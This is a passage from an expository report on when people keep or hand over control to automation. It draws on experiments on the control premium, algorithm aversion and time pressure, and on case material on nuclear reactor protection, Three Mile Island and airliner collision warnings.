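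Owens and colleagues used midpoints of this kind to estimate an average premium of $1.19. The method can assign a premium to someone who never gave up any money. For example, a participant who bets on herself at equal odds, and on her partner when he is 20 points ahead, gets a midpoint of 10 points, or $2. Counting such participants as zero reduces the average to 62 cents. The $1.19 is about 15 per cent of the $8.04 that participants could expect from a choice, and the 62 cents is about 8 per cent.

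People varied widely around the average. By the stricter count, 18 of the 69 participants whose choices implied a consistent price would pay to keep control, 45 showed no premium, and 6 would pay to avoid it. In later experiments that removed the practical advantages of choosing, most people liked to choose, but a substantial minority preferred not to.

The preference for betting on oneself also depended on the gap between the two chances. When they were within 10 points of each other, people bet on themselves in 65.8 per cent of choices, compared with the 53.8 per cent that their beliefs implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. This suggests that a taste for control influences close choices but has little effect when the other party is clearly better.

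The method may understate the premium. The honesty rule set a participant's own answer against a lottery, and someone who likes to depend on herself might overstate her chance of being right in order to avoid the lottery, so her preference would look like overconfidence. Seeing the estimates on the screen may also have discouraged people from choosing the worse bet. Another 22 participants chose between the questions without giving estimates, and they bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, although the difference from the main groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

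The published version, *The Control Premium* (2014), puts the rate implied by beliefs at 56.4 per cent, and a reference entry, *Control premium*, puts the actual rate at 65 per cent. This gap is wider than in the main groups of the 2012 version, but the estimated cost of control is the same, at 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings.

A participant might also have avoided betting on her partner because she knew less about him. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave some groups more information, including the partner's own estimate of his chances and, in one group, his score on an earlier quiz. The average premium per person rose, although it should have shrunk if uncertainty were the cause. The excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared in the best-informed group, but much of that drop came from a few people who repeatedly bet on their partner when it was the worse bet. With fewer than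 35 people in each group, the test cannot rule out a modest effect of uncertainty.

### Authority, interference and blame

Other experiments have found under-delegation, in which people keep decisions they would gain by handing over. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening and by Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot as showing that people prefer to make decisions themselves when they deal with other people. It cites Bartling, Fehr and Herz, along with Owens and colleagues, as finding that people keep control even at a material cost. It also describes an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people disliked having others affect their payoff.

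Owens and colleagues interpret the work by Fehr's group as evidence that people value power over others. In the quiz, a participant who bet on herself gained only independence, because she gained no power over her partner and their interests did not conflict. An operator who takes back control of a valve from a computer also gains no power over another person, so the quiz may be the better guide to her choice, although her partner is a machine.

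Expecting to answer for the result is one reason operators keep a decision, but the prospect of blame can also lead people to delegate. Owens and colleagues cite experiments in which people used an intermediary to shift the blame for a harmful choice. Whether blame makes an operator keep a decision or delegate it may depend on who will have to answer for it once she has handed it over. The quiz didn't test this, because nobody in it could harm anyone.

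### When people prefer the algorithm

Algorithm aversion is less general than its name suggests. In the airline study, 54 per cent of the people who had seen no forecasts chose the model's forecasts over their own, as did 60 per cent of those who had seen only their own. The opposite tendency, preferring advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person, is often called algorithm appreciation. Later research has often found people willing to rely on algorithms, particularly when they have not seen the algorithms make mistakes, and some researchers now doubt that people are averse to algorithms by default.

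In a supplementary study to their work on adjustable forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants forecasts from either an algorithm or another person without expertise, and told them that these missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the forecasts, 46 per cent accepted the algorithm's and 21 per cent the person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised these shares to 69 and 41 per cent, a similar increase for each.

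At the same stated accuracy, people were more than twice as willing to give up their own forecasts for an algorithm's as for another person's, but most kept their own in both cases. Much of the reluctance to use the algorithm may therefore be a reluctance to hand the decision to anyone. A small right to intervene reduces that reluctance, whether the other forecaster is a machine or a person.

### From students to operators

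The laboratory participants in the 2015 studies averaged 21 to 24 years old and the online participants 33 to 34. None had made these forecasts for a living, and a poor choice cost them little. In the first study, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

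Surveys show that professionals leave algorithms unused outside the laboratory. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists by Vrieze and Grove, in which only 31 per cent used algorithms to make clinical predictions. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 professional forecasters and found that many either used no algorithm or gave one too little weight. These surveys do not show whether professionals do this out of distrust, habit or a wish to decide for themselves.

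Training may even make people more reluctant to hand over decisions. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, published in 1986, people with expertise in a subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, describe research in which professionals were in some cases less willing to rely on an algorithm than on human advice, but they stress that this depends heavily on context. An aversion rate measured in students would not carry over to pilots or control-room staff.

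Operators also often have information that the machine lacks. Students and the model worked from the same data, so a student had little basis for overruling it. But the operator at the chemical works may know that a technician is testing the pressure sensor. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that an algorithm lacks. An operator who insists on a say in that case is not showing aversion. She would also need time to use what she knows, whereas the participants in these experiments chose who would decide before the paid forecasts began.

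## Experiments on short deadlines and forced handovers

People need time to form their own view of a decision, so a short deadline may make them rely more on a machine's advice. Laboratory experiments on this have had mixed results. In most of them, the person keeps authority over the final answer, and the deadline can change only how much weight she gives the advice. In research on adaptive automation, the system takes control of part of the task when the person seems overloaded.

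### Matching faces in 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Border officers must decide whether a traveller is the person in a passport photograph. People typically misjudge 20 to 30 per cent of pairs of unfamiliar faces even in good conditions, and professionals can be no better than novices. Facial recognition software is often more accurate, but some organisations use it only to advise an employee, who makes the decision and may have less than a minute for each passenger.

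In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested whether people use automated advice differently when they see the faces for less time. They recruited 129 people online in the United States, few of whom probably had professional experience of face matching. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, a third shown for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10.

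After the faces disappeared, the participant answered "same" or "different" and marked how sure she was. The screen then showed a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and she gave her final answer without seeing the faces again. She could take as long as she liked over both answers, so the deadline limited only her time to look at the faces.

The simulated system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3 per cent), and the researchers gave participants this figure in the instructions. The real software behind it had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing its answer on two pairs in each time condition. They chose pairs with similarity scores near the borderline between "same" and "different".

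The table shows how accurate people were before and after the advice. The initial figures follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Time to see the faces | Right before advice | Right after advice | Gain | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

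The advice helped significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10, while the gain at 5 seconds did not differ clearly from either. People also changed their answers more often after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10.

Hua and colleagues interpret the extra changes as greater reliance on the system. But they also note that people who had less time made more initial mistakes, so accurate advice contradicted them more often. This seems to explain most of the effect. The advice reduced errors by about 40 per cent at 2 and 5 seconds and by 38 per cent at 10 seconds, so people were hardly more willing to defer to the system after a short look than after a long one.

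People's confidence in their first answer made a much bigger difference. They switched to correct advice on 30 per cent of the pairs where they had marked that answer as a guess, but on only 7 per cent of those where they had been "definitely" sure. For wrong advice, the figures were 33 and 7 per cent. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators weigh trust in the machine against confidence in themselves. The similar rates for correct and wrong advice also suggest that people had little way to tell them apart once the faces were gone.

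Wrong advice led people to abandon correct answers. Accuracy on the pairs with wrong advice fell by 44 per cent of its initial level in the 2-second condition, 45 per cent in the 5-second and 31 per cent in the 10-second. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people under more pressure would accept more of the system's errors. The results broadly fit that prediction, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Each condition had only two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

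Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier experiment with the same aim, using faces from the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. They preregistered both experiments. The earlier results followed the predicted pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. They suspect a ceiling effect, because participants were unexpectedly accurate without help, which left few errors for the advice to correct. They chose a different test for the later experiment to avoid this problem.

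Their explanation is plausible, and it fits the idea that advice helps hurried people mainly because they make more mistakes when rushed. But a success after a failure on another test is weaker evidence than two successes.

### The same task over 1,000 decisions

Suppose an office has to make 1,000 of these decisions. It could leave each one to a person alone, give the person advice, or let the machine decide. At the accuracy measured in the experiment, the number of wrong decisions would be:

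| Time to see the faces | Person alone | Person with advice | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 372 | 224 | 77 |
| 5 seconds | 345 | 207 | 77 |
| 10 seconds | 324 | 202 | 77 |

Advice prevents more errors than extra time does here. Giving an unaided person 10 seconds instead of 2 prevents 48 errors, while giving her advice after 2 seconds prevents 148. With that advice, she still makes 147 more errors than the machine would make alone. Giving her the advice after 10 seconds reduces that difference only to 125.

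The number of answers people changed shows roughly where the extra errors come from. Across the three time conditions, the machine would be wrong in 77 of 1,000 decisions, and people would correct about 20 of these. The machine would be right in the other 923, but people would get about 155 of them wrong, nearly always by keeping their first answer. When people disagreed with the machine, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

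Most of these errors are what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. A person who accepted every recommendation would have easily beaten the average participant, even with a 2-second deadline. Human oversight made the decisions worse in this experiment, even though participants knew exactly how accurate the system was.

An office should not switch to full automation on these figures alone. The table counts all errors equally, but wrongly accepting an impostor may matter much more than delaying an honest traveller. Half the pairs in the experiment showed two different people, whereas impostors are presumably rare at a real border. A border officer can also look at the traveller again when her judgment differs from the software's result. Hua and colleagues also mention having the person and the machine judge independently and combining their answers statistically, which in earlier research produced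 better results than either achieved alone.

### Luggage screening, where pressure made no difference

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no evidence that time pressure made people depend more on advice. They had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, and randomly gave each person either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then explored it through a small window they moved with a mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of each bag participants examined.

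For half of the 240 bags, an automated aid showed its answer before the image appeared. It was right 85 per cent of the time. In every 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, it missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms. The researchers told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and let them decide whether to follow it. If a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded the answer as "no weapon", which let the bag through.

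Participants searching for weapons were right on 90.4 per cent of bags when they had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5. Those with less time missed more weapons in particular. The aid's effect on accuracy, response time and the area searched did not differ significantly between the two groups, as it should have if the shorter deadline had made participants depend more on the aid. Both groups used the aid to some extent, since they examined less of a harmless bag when they had its verdict. But on average it made them slightly less accurate, with 86.3 per cent of answers right compared with 88.3 per cent without it.

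Stephen Rice and David Keller had found the opposite in 2009, according to Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an aid of high or low reliability. Those under time pressure were again more likely to depend on the aid. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made overall performance worse when the aid was unreliable. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be a way to stop people from neglecting good automation. The face-matching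 results offer little support for this, because people who saw the faces for only 2 seconds still did much worse than the machine.

### Why the results differ

Rieger and colleagues think the tightness of the deadline is part of the explanation. The earlier experiments put people under much greater pressure, which may have forced them to rely on the aid. In the luggage experiment, people with a 5-second limit took 3.2 seconds on average to give a correct answer, so many could form their own view in time. In the face-matching task, the 2-second limit was restrictive, since people without a deadline typically take 5 or 6 seconds to compare two faces. The 10-second limit probably put them under little pressure.

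The experiments also differ in how much people could gain by following the aid. The face-matching system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and people alone about 65 per cent. The luggage aid, at 85 per cent, was less accurate than people working without it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite an estimate that automation may do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. The luggage result suggests that a fixed threshold is too simple, because even an aid above it can hinder people who are good at the task.

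Rieger and colleagues therefore argue that their participants were sensible not to depend too much on the aid. This is more convincing for people who had 10 seconds than for those who had 5. The researchers calculated sensitivity, a score for how well someone distinguishes bags with weapons from bags without, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. The aid scored 2.59, the 10-second group 2.81 and the 5-second group 1.96. People with 5 seconds might have done better by relying on the aid more, particularly when it found no weapon, since that verdict was right 22 times out of 23.

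A later experiment by Rieger and Manzey supports the idea that reliability matters. As Hua and colleagues describe it, people searched medical X-rays with and without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made them less accurate, but the aid reduced this effect. They also searched less when they had both the aid and a short deadline, which suggests they relied on the aid more.

Task difficulty also matters. Tunstall and Rice varied it and found that time pressure was less beneficial when targets were easy to find. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with no aid, an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, or one that was right half the time. The advice was more useful for shapes that were hard to classify. People answered more slowly with the 50 per cent aid than with no aid, so poor advice can also take up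 some of the available time.

These three explanations overlap. A short deadline or a difficult task makes the person less accurate, so a reliable machine's advice helps her more. If she is still as accurate as the machine under a deadline, she has little reason to defer to it. This would explain the main results, but nobody has tested it across these tasks, which differ in other ways. For example, people matching faces gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it, whereas in the luggage task the advice came first.

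People may also rely on advice more under time pressure without using it any better. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, asked participants to accept or reject a machine's choice of uncrewed vehicle for each mission. With 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. They used it more accurately when the system was more transparent, meaning it gave them more information about how it worked.

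### When the machine takes over the task

Participants in all these experiments could reject the advice, so they kept their authority however much they relied on it. The experiments therefore cannot show how people respond when a machine takes over the task without their permission.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied this with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, tuning a radio when called, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and managing fuel levels.

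The automation could take over any of the four jobs. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. In the voluntary condition, a switch on the screen turned red when the estimate was too high, suggesting that the aviator hand over a particular job. It turned green when the estimate was low enough for the aviator to take one back. The aviator decided whether to hand over or take back a job. In the forced condition, the automation took over and returned jobs automatically, and the aviator could not prevent or reverse this.

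The voluntary condition resembles consent mode, and the forced condition is full automatic action. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under both conditions with a panel that displayed the automation's reasons, and for ten minutes under both without it. The panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handover, and gave the aviator some influence over how the automation made decisions.

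The table gives the average results. The questions about comprehension and perception came up during pauses in the task, and their scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Forced, no reasons | Voluntary, no reasons | Forced, with reasons | Voluntary, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception of current details | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
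| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Rating of the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handovers, which was the clearest result for understanding. However, one comprehension question was about which jobs had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who made the switch themselves should remember that more easily, so the scores may exaggerate how much better they understood everything else. Aviators were also worse at noticing current details, such as which warning lights were on, when they controlled the handovers.

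Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers increased trust, based on a combined measure that included questionnaires, use of the automation and eye movements. The trust questionnaires alone showed no significant difference. The only individual measure that differed after correcting for the number of tests was how much aviators looked at the fuel job while the automation was doing it. They looked at it less when they had chosen to hand it over.

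The researchers interpret less watching as more trust, but aviators in the forced condition had good reason to watch the automation whether or not they trusted it, because it could return the fuel job at any moment. Among British railway signallers, close watching was not a sign of low trust. Less watching is also not always desirable. The researchers set the automation to do each job about as well as a novice, or slightly better, so it made mistakes worth catching.

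Overall, whether handovers were voluntary or forced had no significant effect on workload, either on the researchers' combined measure or in the aviators' own ratings. Voluntary handovers might have been expected to increase it, because the aviator has to consider each suggestion while doing everything else. Forced ones avoid that decision but can catch him unprepared. Scores on the radio job were much higher with voluntary handovers than with forced ones: 62 compared with 48 when no reasons were displayed, and 77 compared with 41 when they were. Aviators may have been better than the automation at judging which job to give up.

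The findings on displaying the automation's reasons are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel showing these reasons increased workload and made it harder to anticipate what would happen next. They recommend hiding it during demanding flying and showing it in training or on request. Their averages support them on comprehension, which was lower with the panel, but contradict them on other measures. Scores for anticipating events were 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Aviators also appear to have multitasked more efficiently and responded better to the warning lights with the panel. Either these averages or the conclusions must contain a mistake, so the recommendation to hide the panel needs further support. The averages for comprehension and gaze do agree with what the researchers say about voluntary handovers.

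The sample was small, and ten minutes is too short to study how trust develops over months. A desktop task has none of the physical danger of flying. Because the forced condition had no override, the experiment cannot separate the effect of an unexpected takeover from that of being unable to undo it. Many pilots might accept a machine that acts first if they could take back control immediately.

Vogl and colleagues did not vary time pressure either. They recommend that the automation ask for consent by default and take control by force only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision or loss of control. In those cases, they want it to clearly justify the takeover and let the crew regain control quickly. In fighters with automatic recovery, the system takes control this way when the pilot has no time left to consent. The aviators in the experiment never faced such an emergency, so their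 reactions to losing the radio or fuel job may poorly predict how they would feel about a takeover that saved the aircraft.

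## Nuclear reactors: automatic protection in the first minutes

In an emergency at a nuclear power station, automation takes control without operator approval, much as Vogl and colleagues recommend for aircraft. A protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when measurements cross limits that engineers set years earlier. Regulators require this advance delegation because some faults develop faster than a control-room crew can diagnose them. Operators run the plant the rest of the time and can shut it down themselves. It is harder to decide whether they should be able to stop the protection system once it has started.

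### From sensor to shutdown

A German standard, KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), describes the chain of equipment. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure and neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power. Each sensor feeds a channel, which ends in a device that compares the reading with a limit. If the reading crosses the limit, the device sends a signal to a logic stage. This stage combines the signals from several channels, for example by requiring a signal from two out of three.

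Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real fault and a 1 per cent chance of signalling a false one. A system that acted on any single channel out of three would miss almost nothing, but it would have a 3 per cent chance of a false shutdown. If it needed all three to agree, it would almost never shut down falsely but would miss 3 per cent of real faults. With two out of three, the chance of either error is about 0.03 per cent:

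3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but a manufacturing defect could disable all three at once. KTA therefore asks designers to detect each accident through at least two physically different measurements, such as neutron flux and pressure, each with its own group of channels. One group can then detect the accident even if a shared defect disables the other.

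Many power stations use pressurised-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core without boiling. To shut one down, the protection system typically cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay continues to produce heat, at about 6 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and more than 1 per cent an hour later, so the core still needs cooling. If the pressure in the cooling circuit falls too low, which suggests a leak, the system starts pumps that inject more water.

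Under the German standard, protection signals take priority over ordinary control signals. Designers may let people start, interrupt or reset a protective action by hand only in justified exceptions.

### The first 30 minutes

The standard also requires designers to ensure that controlling an accident does not depend on a manual protective action in the first 30 minutes. In its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and to work without human help.

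Operators still deal with milder problems. In an example from ONR, a "High" alarm signals an undesirable trend that the operator can correct while the plant is still within its normal range. A "High High" alarm signals that the plant has left that range, and an automatic system responds.

Other texts differ in how firmly they set the period and which exceptions they allow:

| Text | Period in which safety should not depend on operators | Flexibility |
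|---|---|---|
| ONR principles | About 30 minutes | Existing plants can argue for earlier action case by case |
| German standard | 30 minutes | Justified exceptions for very rare events |
| Western European regulators' reference levels | 30 minutes | Earlier actions need justification, clear procedures and regular simulator practice |
| International Atomic Energy Agency guidance | For example, 30 minutes in the control room or 60 elsewhere in the plant | Designers must justify and validate the time for each reactor |
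| ANSI/ANS-58.8 (US standard, 1994) | 5, 10 or 20 minutes for diagnosis, plus time to act | Longer periods for rarer events |

The 30-minute period also starts at different moments in the texts. The Western European period starts with the event, while the British regulator ONR counts from when operators receive an indication that the plant needs a safety system. If a leak causes no alarm for 5 minutes, operators have 25 minutes after the alarm under the Western European rule and 30 under the British one.

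Suppose a crew could diagnose a fault 12 minutes after the alarm and act in another 4, finishing at 16 minutes, well within the 25 minutes available. ONR would still normally expect automation, because a designer may not assume that the crew starts to act before 30 minutes, and so finishes before 34. The 18 minutes between the estimated diagnosis and the earliest start the designer may assume are a safety margin. If diagnosis took 35 minutes, the designer would have to assume that the crew starts to act then.

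The rule limits what designers may rely on, but operators may still act during the 30 minutes by starting a safety system early or repairing one that has failed. They should not be able to disable or reduce a working system while a protection signal still requires it.

### Where the numbers came from

The British 30-minute rule requires designers to provide enough automatic capacity, such as a large enough supply of cooling water, to get through the period when operators are most likely to make mistakes. ONR explains that this period comes immediately after an event begins, when operators are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening. The 30 minutes is not an estimate of how long they need. ONR accepts shorter times for some simple jobs. A crane driver, for instance, is already attending to the load and can make it safe by stopping the crane.

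American designers often used a "ten-minute rule". In *Safety Related Operator Action*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, Bott and Haas report that the rule had no written basis. An industry group drafted a standard around it in 1973, but the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, wanted more automation and suggested much longer periods, such as an hour. A 1976 draft proposed 10 minutes for the less severe accidents and 20 for the rest. Its writers acknowledged that they lacked the data to justify these figures.

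The 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8 drew some of its data from simulator measurements, according to *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014). For events expected at least once in ten years, the standard allows 5 minutes to diagnose the problem, 1 to begin acting and 1 for each manipulation, such as operating a switch. It therefore allows 7 minutes for an action with one manipulation, compared with 14 for rarer events and 26 for the rarest.

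Lee and colleagues, engineers at a South Korean reactor design company, argue that it is too cautious to assume operators take 30 minutes to act in every event. For one type of pipe break, Korean safety analyses used 30 minutes, while the American design the plants were based on used 10. Assuming a faster response makes the calculated accident milder, but it does not make the plant safer unless operators really act that quickly.

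In 1995, an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised the NRC against using the standard to decide when to require automation, because the technical basis for its times was not available for review. The NRC nevertheless consulted an earlier edition when plants proposed to replace automatic actions with manual ones. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warns that operators cannot substitute for the automatic protection of safety limits.

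The notice also shows how easily plants can underestimate the time operators need. At Salem, a plant in New Jersey, a revised procedure gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch emergency cooling to another water supply after a small leak. The most demanding case was a valve failing to close automatically, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the tests left out the extra work it would cause.

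The case for automation also rests on estimates of human error. In 1982, the NRC assumed that in every 10,000 demands, automatic controls would fail once, while trained operators would fail 100 times in the stressful early period and 10 times later. NRC's *Item B-17*, which records these figures, treats the whole analysis as highly uncertain. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

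### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at nearly full power. At about 4 am, the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor's cooling water, so the cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. Three seconds after the pumps stopped, a relief valve opened automatically to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after they stopped, the protection system shut the reactor down.

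The pressure dropped, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The valve's light on the control panel went out, so the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, and the panel had no direct indication of the valve's position.

After two minutes, the pressure had fallen far enough for emergency injection to start automatically. Two pumps sent about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the cooling circuit. About two and a half minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The circuit was now losing water faster than the pump replaced it.

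The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit. The tank normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which absorbs changes in pressure. If water fills the tank ("going solid"), even a small change in temperature or flow can cause a large swing in pressure. The operators had been trained to avoid this. When the level rose quickly, they concluded that the pumps were adding too much water.

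In normal operation, a high water level in the pressuriser means that the circuit is full. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose while the circuit was losing water. No instrument directly measured the water level around the core. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to spot the important readings.

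At 8 minutes, an operator found that backup water was not reaching the steam generators. The backup pumps had started automatically, but two valves in their pipes were closed. He opened them, but this did not stop the leak from the reactor's cooling circuit.

The main coolant pumps then began to vibrate because steam was mixing with the water, and operators switched them off in two stages, after about 73 and 100 minutes. Without the pumps to circulate the remaining coolant, water no longer covered the upper part of the core, which overheated. Operators did not stop the leak until they closed a second valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. About half the core melted, although the plant released little radiation.

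The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if staff had kept emergency cooling on in the early stages. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was disuse, since the operators overrode automation that was doing better than they were.

### Why cutting back seemed right

The operators at Three Mile Island had good reason to fear too much water, and their action would have been suitable if emergency injection had started by mistake. When that happens in a running reactor, the injection can fill the pressuriser and force water through the safety valves. A valve may then stick open and cause the kind of leak that injection is supposed to counter. An industry paper with staff comments from the NRC (2008) describes this hazard, in which operators have only a few minutes to stop the injection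 or make another valve available.

Operators were also familiar with false starts of emergency injection. Bott and Haas found enough data to analyse how long operators took to reset it after these starts. An operator who had experienced a false start would have some reason to suspect another.

Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and the crew cut back injection when the pressuriser level rose. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so the core was not damaged. Engineers at the company that made both reactors warned internally about the error, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

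The timing fits ONR's view that operators are most likely to err soon after an event begins. But the crew misread the plant for more than two hours, so a shortage of time cannot fully explain their errors. More time did not help them much while they relied on misleading instruments and training for the wrong event. ONR also cautions that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

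### Whether operators should be able to stop protection

Designers usually ask how long operators have before they must act, but at Three Mile Island the operators would have done better to leave the injection pumps alone. Bott and Haas point out that the American draft criteria of the 1970s set the time for carrying out a necessary action correctly but did not address the irreversible consequences of a wrong one.

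The pressure was still below the level that had started the injection, so a lock of the kind ONR expects would have kept the pumps running.

Such a lock is dangerous if the protection signal is wrong. If several sensors falsely showed low pressure, the pumps would keep filling a circuit that was already full, and operators who recognised the mistake could not stop them. ONR protects only a "correct" safety action from interference, but in practice it judges correctness by whether the protection signal is still present. Voting among sensors and using different kinds of measurement make a persistent false signal unlikely but not impossible.

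People may also have to deal with failures that designers did not foresee. At Three Mile Island, people found the backup valves closed and opened them, and eventually stopped the leak. Bott and Haas list operators' adaptability and ability to correct their own errors among the reasons for wanting them in extreme events, though the same qualities make their behaviour hard to predict. The accident does not justify excluding operators from the first half-hour.

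The NRC let operators keep the power to reduce injection but restricted when they could use it. Within about a week of the accident, it told plants with reactors from the same manufacturer generally to keep high-pressure injection running for at least 20 minutes, and until the cooling water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators could use this temperature margin to tell a full circuit from a boiling one, which they had been unable to do from the pressuriser level. Plants later adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, which operators can follow to respond to the plant's condition even if they have not yet identified the cause.

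### New reactors with fewer operator duties

Some new designs depend even less on operators, for example by using gravity or natural circulation to cool the core without pumps. In October 2024, the NRC proposed rules for advanced reactors under which staff at some plants would not need individual NRC licences. Their employer would have to show that the plant could control accidents without human action, and that plausible human errors could not disable the features that protect it. Staff would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

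In Britain, ONR expects designers of new facilities to follow the 30-minute rule as far as is reasonably practicable. The rule comes from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, which is mostly guidance and is not sufficient on its own as a design standard.

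## Airliner collision warnings: when the machine outranks the controller

The standard system for preventing collisions between airliners can only tell pilots to climb or descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, whereas a reactor's protection system can drop the control rods automatically. International rules nevertheless rank the collision system's instructions above those of the air traffic controller, who normally decides each aircraft's altitude. The rules made this clear only after a 2002 accident in which one crew followed the controller and the other followed the collision system.

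Airliners get collision warnings from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), known internationally as ACAS. A booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces it to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them because unnecessary alarms near busy airports would have made pilots lose confidence in them. After another collision in 1986, Congress required larger passenger aircraft in US airspace to carry TCAS II, the version that recommends manoeuvres. European countries began to require it in 2000.

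### How the system chooses a manoeuvre

Aircraft carry transponders, which reply to radio signals from ground radar. TCAS sends its own signals to other aircraft's transponders and receives the same kind of reply. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and the reply usually includes its altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

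From successive replies, the computer finds how fast the two aircraft are converging, and calculates:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart may be seconds or many minutes from a collision, so time is a better guide to danger than distance. But aircraft that converge very slowly can be close together while the calculated time to collision is still long. TCAS therefore also issues alerts when aircraft are within a minimum distance of each other.

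Collision warning systems issue two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, announced as "traffic, traffic", prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but pilots must not manoeuvre in response to it alone. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. According to slides the FAA presented in 2024, traffic advisories come 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach and resolution advisories 15 to 35 seconds before.

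If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange data and select opposite vertical directions. A pilot who does the opposite of what her advisory says is therefore likely to fly towards the path the other aircraft is taking to avoid her.

### A head-on encounter

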